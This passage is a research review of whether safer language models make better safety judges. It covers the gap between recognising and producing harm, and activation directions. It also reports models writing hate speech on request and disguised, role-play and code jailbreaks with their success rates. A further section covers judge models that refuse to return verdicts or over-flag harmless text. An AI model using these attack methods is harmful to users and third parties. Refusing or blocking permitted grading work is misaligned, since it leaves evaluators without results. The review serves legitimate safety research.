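### Five models that both detected and wrote hate speech

The study closest to a direct test is *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2025), which tested the same models in both roles. The researchers collected TikTok and YouTube comments on videos by Ethiopian public figures. The models labelled 1,000 comments in each of five categories: English, English mixed with Ethiopian languages, Afaan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrigna. Expert annotators had judged half of the comments in each category to be hateful.

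The researchers then asked five of the models to write hate speech about people from particular social groups. All five complied, three of them at once, but GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B hesitated and needed some reassurance. The table compares these reactions with the models' results as judges. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Reaction to the request | Accuracy in English | Recall in English | False positive rate in English | Accuracy in the three Ethiopian languages |
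|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | hesitated | 88% | 86% | 11% | 47–51% |
| Llama 3 8B | hesitated | 78% | 97% | 41% | 45–49% |
| DeepSeek 7B | complied at once | 84% | 90% | 21% | 45–54% |
| Mistral 7B | complied at once | 68% | 100% | 65% | 49–51% |
| Qwen 1.8B | complied at once | 66% | 62% | 29% | 47–50% |

In English, the two models that hesitated averaged 83% accuracy, against 73% for the other three. This fits the assumption about safe models, but the evidence is very weak. The hesitant models came first and third out of five, and two models picked at random would rank at least that high one time in five. GPT-4o is also much more capable than the others, and Qwen, which came last, is the smallest.

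One of the five results may be wrong as well. DeepSeek 7B's English scores are identical to those of a larger Llama 3 model on all four published measures. Their Tigrigna scores also match, and each model's Amharic scores match the other's Afaan Oromo scores. These matches look like a copying error. If DeepSeek actually did worse than Llama 3 8B in English, the hesitant models would take the top two places, but that would still happen by chance one time in ten.

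The results in the three Ethiopian languages don't show whether better-behaved models are better judges, because none of the models did much better than guessing. Mistral, which readily wrote hate speech, had the highest F1 score in all three languages, but only because it called nearly everything hateful. In Amharic, it flagged all 500 hateful comments and 486 of the 500 harmless ones. Its F1 score was 0.67, the same as a judge would get by flagging every comment in a balanced set.

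Mistral's result also shows that a judge can flag too much without being reluctant to write harmful content, so a judge's strictness isn't a reliable sign of how it responds to harmful requests. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that two other models, LLaMA-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b, also tend to call harmless text hateful.

The measure of harmlessness is even cruder than the measure of judging. It records whether a model hesitated before complying, so it can't distinguish a model that produces hate speech once in 20 attempts from one that does so every time. Newer models may differ more in their willingness to comply. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker and Jongen (2026) repeated an earlier study that had used models to generate hate speech, and they found that newer models had safeguards against it. If most current models refuse a plain request, a new test would need harder requests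 to tell them apart.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) also measured safety judgements and behaviour in the same models. But it tested whether each model acted on its own judgements, which doesn't show whether better-behaved models judged more accurately.

### General capability as a common cause

If more harmless models also judge harm more accurately, capability may be the reason, since more capable models may better understand safety training and difficult texts.

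A partial correlation estimates what remains of the link among equally capable models. It needs three ordinary correlations: between harmlessness and judging (HJ), harmlessness and capability (HC), and judging and capability (JC). The formula is:

partial correlation = (HJ − HC × JC) / √((1 − HC²) × (1 − JC²))

The product HC × JC is the correlation that capability alone would create. The formula subtracts this product from the observed correlation, then rescales the result so that 1 still means a perfect match.

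Suppose a study of many models finds correlations of 0.5 between harmlessness and judging, 0.6 between harmlessness and capability, and 0.8 between judging and capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which leaves only 0.02 of the observed 0.5:

(0.5 − 0.48) / √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04

If a team already knew how capable a model was, also knowing its safety record would barely help the team predict how well the model judges harm. A team that looked only at the 0.5 would think the record was a useful guide.

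The scores published by Liu and colleagues allow the same calculation for general quality. They include results on MixEval, a test of multiple-choice and short-answer questions with known answers, which can serve as a rough measure of capability. MixEval scores correlate at about 0.82 with the models' Chatbot Arena ranks and about 0.87 with their accuracy as judges of the human comparisons. Controlling for MixEval scores reduces the correlation between writing and judging from 0.81 to about 0.36. With only 23 models, a correlation that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

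Some of the remaining 0.36 may also reflect capability, since no single test captures all of it. Another result suggests the same. IFEval involves no judging, because it uses a program to check whether a model has followed precise instructions. Yet its correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking was 0.92, higher than that of any test of models as judges (0.81 to 0.89).

Capability could also hide a real link between harmlessness and judging accuracy. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared whether a model complied with a request with whether its response was harmful. These two measures of safety agreed less in smaller models, and the researchers suspect that this is because small models often write incoherent responses, which are hard to grade. A weak model may therefore look harmless because it lacks the ability to write a harmful response.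 If this were common, more capable models would seem less harmless while judging more accurately.

In an invented example, harmlessness correlates at 0.1 with judging accuracy and −0.3 with capability, and capability correlates at 0.8 with judging accuracy. Controlling for capability raises the correlation between harmlessness and judging accuracy to about 0.59. A safety record would seem nearly useless for predicting judging accuracy until the team compared models of similar capability. The correlation between harmlessness and capability probably depends on which models and requests a study uses, so researchers need to measure it each time.

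### What a direct test would need

A convincing test would measure harmlessness, accuracy as a judge and general capability in the same large set of models, with people deciding what counts as harmful. The Chinese benchmark in *Who Judges the Judges?* provides some of this data. It contains 37,660 responses from four models, whose rates of unsafe responses ranged from 11.06% to 28.43%. The paper also scores seven judges against the same safety labels. If the four models graded one another's responses, researchers could compare their ranks as judges with their ranks for harmlessness.

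Four models would be far too few, however. They can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly about 4% of the time, and partial matches would be very weak evidence of a relationship. A study would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3. Many of these would be variants of one another, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence.

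The labels would also need human checks. In the Chinese benchmark, several models produced the initial labels, and three safety experts then checked samples of them. Combining several models' verdicts makes the result depend less on one model's judgment than using GPT-4o's choices did. But if those models share a mistaken idea of harm, it could still affect both rankings. People would have to label at least the responses on which models disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to catch shared errors.

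Unreliable measurements have the opposite effect and make a link look weaker than it is. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, two judges' measurements of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.356. If the judges were equally accurate and made independent errors, a study that used one of them to measure harmlessness would find a correlation of no more than about 0.6 (the square root of 0.356), even if harmlessness perfectly predicted judging accuracy. A small study with noisy measurements could easily miss a link, so a weak result wouldn't rule one out either.

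## Can a model recognise harm that it will still produce?

A model can often recognise harm that it will still produce. It may label a disguised request harmful when asked to judge it, yet write the harmful content when given the same request as an ordinary prompt. Researchers call this the generation-discrimination gap, the difference between what a model recognises as harmful and what it declines to produce. Where the gap is large, a model with a poor safety record may still judge harm accurately.

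These studies provide more direct evidence about the link between a model's own harmlessness and how accurately it judges harm than rankings of different models do. However, nearly all of them ask models to judge requests, while a safety judge mostly grades responses.

### The same request, presented in two ways

In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) disguised 500 harmful requests with a known attack method. They had seven models respond to each request, then asked the same models whether it was harmful. Qwen2.5 72B called all 500 harmful but responded safely to only 21% of them.

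*Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for five of the seven models. The two papers share a first author, an attack method and the figures for Qwen2.5 72B, so they probably describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

| Model | Recognised the request as harmful | Responded safely | Recognised it but responded harmfully |
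|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 63% |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the five models but missed more harmful requests than any other, so a team that chose its judge from this list by safety record would have picked the one with the lowest recall. Five models are too few to show that safer models judge worse. In both families with two models here, the larger model recognised harm better. The larger Qwen model was also safer than the smaller one, but the larger Llama model was less safe.

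### Four possible outcomes

For their later experiments, Ding, Sun and colleagues disguised 120 harmful requests in four ways each, making 480 in total. Each request can have one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model recognises the harm and whether it responds safely. The paper reports the attack success rate and the two outcomes in which verdict and behaviour conflict, so the other two can be calculated by subtraction. For example, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 34% of the requests, including 21% that it had recognised as harmful and 13% that it had not.

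| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised, safe response | 51% | 13% |
| Recognised, harmful response | 21% | 62% |
| Not recognised, safe response | 15% | 6% |
| Not recognised, harmful response | 13% | 19% |

Llama's verdicts matched its behaviour on 64% of requests, while Qwen's matched on only 32%. Outside safety research, this kind of match between what a model writes and how it judges is called generator-validator consistency.

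The table also allows a small test of whether the models were more likely to respond safely to requests they recognised as harmful. Llama responded safely to 71% of the requests it recognised (51 of 72) and 54% of those it didn't (15 of 28). Qwen was no more likely to respond safely to requests it recognised (17%) than to those it didn't (24%). Even Llama's difference may come from the disguises, since a request whose disguise is easy to see through may also be easy to refuse. Two of the disguises drew unsafe responses from Llama only 2% of the time, and the other two did so 60% and 72% of the time.

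### Recognition or general suspicion?

Every request in these tests was harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would score 100%. Qwen2.5 72B could in principle have achieved its perfect score this way.

A model can score perfectly on a test with only harmful requests, both at recognising harm and at responding safely, and still do badly on harmless ones. As one of their defences, Ding, Sun and colleagues added an example of a refusal to Llama's prompt. The model then recognised every harmful request and responded safely to all of them, but its score on school maths problems fell from 88% to 33%, which they attribute to oversensitivity.

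In an older study, *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked four general models to classify 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They also tested an attack that attaches a string of odd text to a request. With the string attached, Vicuna 7B complied with 95% of the harmful requests, but flagged all of them as harmful when it acted as the judge. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each judge wrongly flagged.

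| Judge | Harmless request alone | With a neutral string | With the attack string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% |

The first column shows that the models could tell plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones. The last column undermines the result for attacked requests, because Vicuna flagged every request that carried the attack string, harmful or not. It may have reacted to the string alone. A team might still want to block such requests, but the result isn't evidence that Vicuna recognised harm it would produce.

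When the judges saw only Vicuna's responses, and therefore not the string, the share of attacks that got past both Vicuna and the judge fell from 95% to between 0% and 9%, depending on the judge. This is better evidence of a gap between recognising harm and avoiding it. However, the false positive rates in the table cover only requests, not responses, and Brown and colleagues counted any response without a refusal phrase as harmful.

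Newer results confirm that models can recognise harmful requests when they are stated plainly. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked two models whether requests could cause harm. Qwen2.5 7B flagged 97.1% of 520 harmful requests and none of 1,000 harmless ones. Llama 2 7B flagged 89.0% and 0.2%, respectively. On two other sets of requests, the same Qwen model produced harmful content for 36% and 68% of them under a simple attack. The harmless requests were very easy to judge, though, such as one that asked for three tips for staying healthy.

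Ding, Kuang and colleagues offer indirect evidence about disguised requests. They told models to check each request for harm, refuse if they found any, and otherwise help. This cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 57–74% to 1–5% in three small models. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most three percentage points and maths scores barely moved, so the models were not flagging every request as harmful.

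However, exam questions are neither disguised nor close to harmful. The missing control is harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones. Ding, Sun and colleagues made such requests for training but didn't report how often the models called them harmful. The gap on plain and lightly disguised requests is well supported, but without that control, figures as high as 100% against 21% may overstate it.

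### Changing behaviour or judgement separately

Placing a safety reminder before and after each request made two models safer, but they recognised harm less often. If a model behaved safely because it recognised harm, its recognition should have improved too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reminder cut attack success from 34% to 11%, while overall recognition fell from 72% to 64%. The share of requests that the model handled safely without recognising them as harmful rose from 15% to 27%. In Qwen2.5 7B, attack success fell from 81% to 41% and recognition fell from 75% to 70%.

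Llama seems to have become more cautious, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With the reminder, it refused 26% of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), up from 6%. A few sentences in the prompt can therefore greatly improve a model's safety record without improving its ability to judge harm.

Ding, Sun and colleagues also tried the reverse and trained Qwen2.5 7B to judge harm. They collected 2,520 harmful requests, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge them, and fine-tuned Qwen on Claude's answers. On a new test set, Qwen's verdicts changed more than its behaviour did. Its recognition of harmful requests rose by about 10 percentage points, while attack success fell from 51% to 46%. All the training requests were harmful, however, so Qwen may simply have learned to answer "harmful" more often.

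Ding, Kuang and colleagues kept the instruction to check for harm but removed the one that said what to do next. On two of the most effective attacks, Gemma 2 9B then answered 87% of requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 98% with no defence. However, GPT-4o rated the answers as less harmful, with an average score of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, down from 4.45. So the check alone reduced harm, but it rarely led Gemma to refuse outright.

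### Training a model on its own verdicts

SDGO, the method that gives the paper by Ding, Sun and colleagues its name, tries to close the gap by using a model's judgement to train its behaviour. It needs no human labels and no second model. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes eight responses to each request. The requests are a mix of harmful and harmless ones, some plain and some disguised.
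2. The model then acts as a judge. It decides whether the request is harmful, whether each response is harmful, and whether each response is appropriate. For a harmful request, only a clear refusal is appropriate. For a harmless one, the response has to give real help.
3. A fixed rule turns these verdicts into a reward.
4. Training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

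| Model's verdict on the response | Reward if it judged the request harmful | Reward if it judged the request harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Safe but inappropriate | −1 | −0.5 |
| Harmful | −1 | −0.5 |

The rewards are twice as large for requests that the model considers harmful, but this matters less than it seems. Training uses each reward only in comparison with the other seven for the same request:

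advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model judges a request harmful, refuses it twice and complies six times. The rewards are 1 for each refusal and −1 for each harmful response, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each refusal gets an advantage of 1.73 and each harmful response gets −0.58. Halving all eight rewards would leave the advantages unchanged, because the average and standard deviation would also halve. The model's judgement of the request matters mainly because it determines whether a refusal counts as appropriate. If the model wrongly judges a harmless request to be harmful, training will teach it to refuse that request.

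After three rounds of 2,000 requests each, attack success, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 34% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 81% to 0% in Qwen2.5 7B. On unfamiliar requests, some of which used unfamiliar attacks, attack success was 0% for Llama and 3% for Qwen. Each model's general knowledge score fell by one point. Refusals of the harmless requests that sound alarming rose from 6% to 10% in Llama and from 2% to 6% in Qwen.

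So the original models already had enough judgement to train much safer ones. The training also raised recognition of harmful requests from 72% to 100% in Llama and from 75% to 99% in Qwen, although it rewarded only the models' responses. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same effect, raising recognition to 98% and 100%, respectively.

This is some of the best evidence that harmlessness and judgement share a basis, because a change in one model's behaviour carried over to its verdicts. But the recognition test again included no harmless requests, so it could not distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion, and both models had started to refuse slightly more harmless requests.

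### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The gap would make sense if models represented "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" separately. Researchers can look for this separation in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text as the model processes it.

Many concepts correspond to a direction in these lists. To find a direction for harm, researchers average the activations for a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

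direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

They then scale the result to a length of 1. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 5) for harmless ones, the difference would be (4, −3) and the direction would be (0.8, −0.6). To measure how strongly a new request carries the harm signal, they multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and add the products. The typical harmful request would score 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, and the typical harmless one would score −2.2. In steering, researchers add the direction to a model's activations while it runs and see how its output changes.

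Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the formatting text that follows the instruction, they clustered by whether the model refused the request.

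The harmfulness direction (from the first point) and the refusal direction (from the second) were not very similar. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

Zhao and colleagues point out that clustering alone doesn't show what the later signal represents. A model might accept a harmful request because it has misjudged it as harmless, in which case the later clusters would still reflect the model's judgement of harm, even though that judgement was wrong. Steering with either direction also made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals couldn't be used to distinguish the two directions.

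### The inverted-reply test

Zhao and colleagues separated recognising harm from refusing by using a task in which the two call for opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm therefore has to answer with a word of agreement, while "No", which resembles a refusal, means the model judges the request harmless.

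For a request about making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Steering towards harmfulness changed this to "Certainly", as if the request were dangerous, while steering towards refusal left it at "No". For a dangerous request, the model normally answered "Certainly". Steering either away from harmfulness or towards refusal changed this to "No".

The last result is the most troubling for safety judges, because a stronger push to refuse made the model label a dangerous request harmless. Its assessment of the request may not have changed, however. A reader of the post about the paper objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal to answer, and the reply conceded that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by producing words associated with refusal. If so, the error depends on the answer format. A judge with a strong habit of refusing might miss harm when "No" means harmless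 and flag too much when "No" means unsafe. Alloula and colleagues found that judges followed new rules better once neutral numbers replaced "safe" and "unsafe", which also suggests that the labels themselves affect verdicts.

Deng and colleagues used the same question in a nearly direct test. They identified components that helped two models resist an attack, switched them off or made them five times stronger, and then measured the models' verdicts on plain requests.

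| Model | Harmful requests flagged, components off | Normal strength | Five times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.1% | 97.1% | 44.6% |

In Llama 2, the components that supported safe behaviour also helped the model recognise harm. Strengthening them raised the share of harmless requests it wrongly flagged only from 0.2% to 2.0%. In Qwen, recognising harm didn't depend on the equivalent components, and making them much stronger interfered with it. Moderate changes did little damage, and Qwen still flagged 92.9% of harmful requests when the components were at triple strength. Deng and colleagues conclude that these components mainly recognise harm in Llama 2 and mainly carry out refusals in Qwen. Whether a safer version of a model judges harm better may therefore depend on the model and on which parts the safety training changes.

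### Reading the harm signal directly

A team could detect harmful requests from the model's activations instead of its answers. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that checks whether a request's activations lie closer to the harmful cluster or the harmless one. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B on attacks that had worked. For persuasion attacks on Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. Qwen2 had complied with these requests, even though its activations for most of them lay closer to the harmful cluster.

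That is the most favourable comparison they single out. Across all the attack types, they describe Latent Guard as comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3. They also report that it was particularly good at spotting harmless requests that the model had refused, so it wasn't just flagging everything.

Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had minimal effect on the harm signal. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' results for models that became less harmless after fine-tuning on ordinary data.

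Latent Guard requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders, and these tests covered only requests. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction may vary more across types of risk than the refusal direction does. A detector built from examples of violence might therefore miss fraud, even in a model that refuses both.

### Attacks that weaken the harm signal too

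Some attacks weaken the harm signal itself. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three kinds of attack. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, as the earlier work would predict. An attack that reworded requests suppressed the harm signal instead. An attack that hid requests in computer code suppressed both, leaving signals almost like those of harmless requests.

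The harm signal often returned once the model began to respond. In the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of its responses to the role-play and rewording attacks, both signals were about as strong as in ordinary harmful text, but the model had already started to comply. The code attack produced only a weak signal even at this stage.

This seems to conflict with the high recognition rates for disguised requests, but Ding, Kuang and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two. They compared three models' activations for 100 harmless, 100 harmful and 100 attacked requests. The attacks moved the activations towards the harmless side, as in *HARC*, but adding an instruction to check for harm moved them back. So a model may fail to recognise harm while responding to a request, yet recognise it when asked to check.

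They also deleted words from the prompt one at a time to see which affected the output most. For Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the 15 most influential words included about 33% of the original harmful request when the model was judging, but only 16% when it was responding. For Llama 3.1 the shares were 30% and 21%. So a judge and a chatbot built on the same model are influenced by different parts of the same text, which is one reason the chatbot's failures are weak evidence of the judge's.

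Chua and colleagues used their findings to train safer models. On harmful requests, their method penalises a model unless both signals reach a target strength, m:

penalty = max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

The penalty is zero once both signals reach m. On harmless requests, the method penalises either signal if it rises above zero. It applies the same rules to the start of the model's responses, in case the harm shows up only there.

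Average attack success fell from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests also fell, from 11% to 4% in Llama and from 9% to 3% in Qwen. Another method, RepBend, reduced attack success in Qwen to 2%, but the resulting model refused every harmless request in two tests.

The code attack still succeeded 29% of the time against the new Llama model and 34% against Qwen. Chua and colleagues note that the method strengthens a harm signal that already exists, and that signal was very weak for these requests. The researchers didn't ask the trained models to judge whether requests were harmful, so it is unknown whether the stronger signals also made the models better judges.

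### When models produce better than they judge

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) describes a gap in the other direction for general ability, reporting that models "seem to acquire generation abilities more effectively than understanding", whereas people usually find generation harder. The paper proposes two tests of understanding. A model either picks the right answer from several candidates or answers questions about text it has written, including whether the text is appropriate, which is close to what a safety judge does.

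The paradox is a comparison with people, so it can hold even when a model judges better than it writes. Suppose a model and a group of people both write correct answers to 80% of a set of questions. When they choose from a list instead, the people are right 95% of the time and the model 88%. The model chooses better than it writes, but its understanding is still worse than that of people who write equally well.

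*The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes one case in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then judged the same answer to be wrong, and another in which it couldn't answer a question but graded an answer to it correctly. These are single cases, but they show why a model's skill at a task is an uncertain guide to its skill at grading that task.

The two gaps are compatible because success at generation means something different in each case. A model succeeds at question answering by writing a correct answer, which takes knowledge, whereas it succeeds at a safety test by not writing a harmful answer, which it can do by refusing every request. A model that fails a safety test may therefore recognise that a request is harmful but not reliably refuse such requests.

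A model is therefore likely to be better at recognising harm than at avoiding it when the harm is obvious to anyone who looks for it and the request is designed to prevent a refusal. Most tests in the SDGO and HARC papers are of this type. The reverse is more likely when harm is easy to cause by accident and hard to detect. If a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine because it has learned the wrong figure, it will probably approve the same dose as a judge. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't help, because the user asked an innocent question.

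A judge that resists every known attack could still miss mistakes of this sort. For the team with the customer-service chatbot, they may matter more than disguised requests, since most customers aren't trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

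## Can safety training make a model a worse judge?

Safety training can make a model a worse judge, most clearly when the model or a filter around it declines to give a verdict. Some judges return no verdict on most of the harmful items. The evidence that safety training makes judges flag too much content as harmful is older and mixed. Many judges also keep applying the definition of harm they learned in training, even when asked to use a different one.

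Almost all of this evidence compares finished models that differ in many ways besides safety training, so it can show that a safe model judges badly but rarely that safety training is the cause.

### Missing verdicts

*AfriGuard* had three models grade responses to safe and unsafe prompts in English and ten African languages. It retried each blocked judgement up to three times to rule out ordinary technical faults. The table gives the share that still failed.

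| Judge | Safe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages | Unsafe prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 62.9% | 10.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

The researchers stopped testing Claude Fable 5 early to save money and chose GPT-5.6 Sol as their judge. Reviewers later agreed with at least 87% of its labels in each of three languages. They saw each label before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

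Most of the missing verdicts are on unsafe items. If they were spread evenly across all items, they would have little effect on the results. If Claude Fable 5 graded responses to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts in English, it would return verdicts on about 97 of the safe ones and 37 of the unsafe ones. Unsafe prompts would then make up only 28% of the scored items instead of 50%.

Suppose also that the chatbot being tested gave harmful responses to 20 of the unsafe prompts and none of the safe ones. Its true rate of harmful responses is 10% (20 of 200). If the missing verdicts are unrelated to the responses, about 7 of the 20 harmful responses get a verdict, and the measured rate falls to 5.6%. The rate on unsafe prompts alone stays at 20%, so reporting that rate separately would avoid the problem.

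Separate reporting doesn't help if harmful responses are more likely to go unscored. If the judge declined 18 of the 20 harmful responses and 45 of the 80 safe ones, the total would still be 63 of 100. But only 2 of the 37 scored responses would be harmful, so the measured rate on unsafe prompts would fall from 20% to about 5%. *AfriGuard* sorts the failures by prompt, not by response, so its figures don't show whether harmful responses were more likely to go unscored.

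On a balanced set of safe and unsafe prompts, about 95% of Claude Fable 5's English failures would be on unsafe prompts. Whatever blocked these items could therefore distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones fairly well. But the missing verdict is on the response, and the response to an unsafe prompt may have been a perfectly safe refusal.

A team can overlook missing verdicts for a long time. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model tested with Claude as the judge. One part of the test has six safety items, each scored from 1 to 10, and Claude refused to score two of them, whatever the response. The average left those two items out, as it had in all eight of the project's earlier reports. The refusal arrived as a normal reply with a special code, so a program that checked only for errors would have missed it.

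In this case the request seems to have triggered the judge's refusals. The same two items went missing for all six models, from one that almost never refused harmful requests to one that refused 97% of them. The comparison was therefore still fair on the four remaining items, but it no longer covered the two requests that the judge treated as most sensitive. Menezes and colleagues now report the number of scored items beside each average and list the judge's refusals separately.

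*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of how wording affects judges, also counts refusals separately from replies that a program can't read. A clearer answer format can fix an unreadable reply but probably won't fix a refusal, even though the two look the same in a spreadsheet.

A failed judgement can look like a real verdict. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests how models handle biology prompts, the judge Palmyra X5 labelled 58.1% of 2,298 responses "non-responsive", while two other judges gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5% of them. A manual check found that the responses Palmyra X5 had labelled this way contained long technical answers. The main analysis counted "non-responsive" as a refusal, so these labels would have made the tested models look far more cautious than they were. The researchers left the label out of their refusal count for these runs.

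Missing verdicts also affect research on judges. Alloula and colleagues used only evaluations in which fewer than 2% of verdicts were missing. This excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 from some tests on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests with human-labelled responses, because content filtering had removed more than 10% of its verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber likewise dropped three OpenAI models. These exclusions are reasonable, but they remove the judges with the tightest restrictions. A study could therefore find that safe models judge well partly because it excluded safe models with too many missing verdicts.

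### The model or a filter around it

A model may refuse to judge an item, or a separate filter may block the request or the reply. Only the refusal reflects the model's own dispositions. If a filter is responsible, the same model might judge every item without it.

*AfriGuard* doesn't separate the two causes. Menezes and colleagues attribute their missing scores to a safety layer in the API, the interface through which programs use the model. *RefusalBench* indirectly supports this explanation. In one set of runs, the vast majority of refusals by Anthropic's models were marked as content-filtered, but these models were answering biology prompts, not judging other models' answers.

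Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024), in *Please note that I'm just an AI*, asked 16 models whether social media posts were offensive. They ran 14 of the models from openly available weights, so those models' refusals probably came from the models themselves rather than a company's filter. Llama 2 13B refused to answer about 48% of the time overall, with rates from 34% to 63% depending on the prompt. It often treated a question about an offensive post as if the question itself were offensive.

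But the smaller and larger Llama 2 models rarely refused, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 almost always gave an answer, so safety training doesn't have to stop a model from judging. Among current models, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed to return a verdict, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had the lowest average attack success rate in *CompanionSafe*. A developer can apparently make a model family that refuses harmful requests and still grades harmful text.

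For a team that can use a model only through its API, it makes little practical difference whether the model or a filter refuses, because the team gets no verdict either way. The difference does affect how the team should read the model's safety record. If researchers measured harmlessness through the same API, part of the good record may be due to the filter blocking harmful requests. The same filter could also block material the team wants graded. Among such products, those with better safety records could therefore return fewer verdicts, even if the underlying models judge equally well.

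### Too many flags

A safety-trained model might also answer but call too much text harmful. In an early example from *Don't Go To Extremes*, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B often mistook harmless statements for hate speech when the statements mentioned both a sensitive group and a sensitive topic. One such statement was a news item about vandals who had targeted a Black woman's home. The problem largely disappeared on a dataset whose harmless examples didn't combine the two.

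The study compared recall with precision. Recall is higher than precision when the judge flags more posts than are hateful. On one dataset, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. GPT-3.5's recall and precision were much closer, with precision slightly higher.

Safety training is only one possible explanation. Dönmez and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on posts from one of the same collections and found the opposite error: the model identified only 19% of the offensive posts on average. *Don't Go To Extremes* used a prompt with six labelled examples and asked about hate speech, while Dönmez's team asked whether a post was offensive. A tendency that reverses between two similar tasks is hard to explain by safety training alone. Mistral 7B, which wrote hate speech as soon as researchers asked, also flagged nearly everything in Amharic. In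 Selvaganapathy and Nasim's comparison, the models with more safety training classified hate speech more accurately.

Recent results don't show a general tendency to over-flag either. When models classified prompts in African languages for *AfriGuard*, commercial models rarely made either kind of error. Among the open general-purpose models, the less accurate ones tended to flag more harmless prompts. This fits a lack of skill in the language better than an excess of caution. (Guard models varied, with some flagging too much and others missing harm.)

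*When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) studied everyday dangers that appear in a photo but not in the user's question. Each judge received the question, a written warning about the danger, and a model's response. GPT-4o matched the human verdict on 94% of items and GPT-5 on 83%, which might seem to show that newer models are stricter. Lou and colleagues explain that the GPT-5 models put too much weight on whether a response strictly violated the warning.

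In their examples, however, GPT-5 was too lenient. A user looking at her phone on a treadmill asked whether her plan to run five kilometres was feasible. The response gave training tips and didn't mention the danger of using a phone while running. GPT-5 passed the response because it didn't contradict the warning. Another user asked about old, mouldy chopsticks, and the response confused them with a toilet brush. GPT-5 passed this response too, because it recommended replacing them.

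The published scores also suggest that GPT-5 was lenient. If the F1 score treats "safe" as the positive class, at least two-thirds of GPT-5's errors were unsafe responses that it judged safe. Safety training may have nothing to do with this. The judging instructions said that a response was safe if it didn't contradict the warning, so in the treadmill case GPT-5 applied the rule as written. The human judges followed a stricter rule, under which the response had to point out the danger. A clearer instruction might remove much of the gap between GPT-5's verdicts and the human ones.

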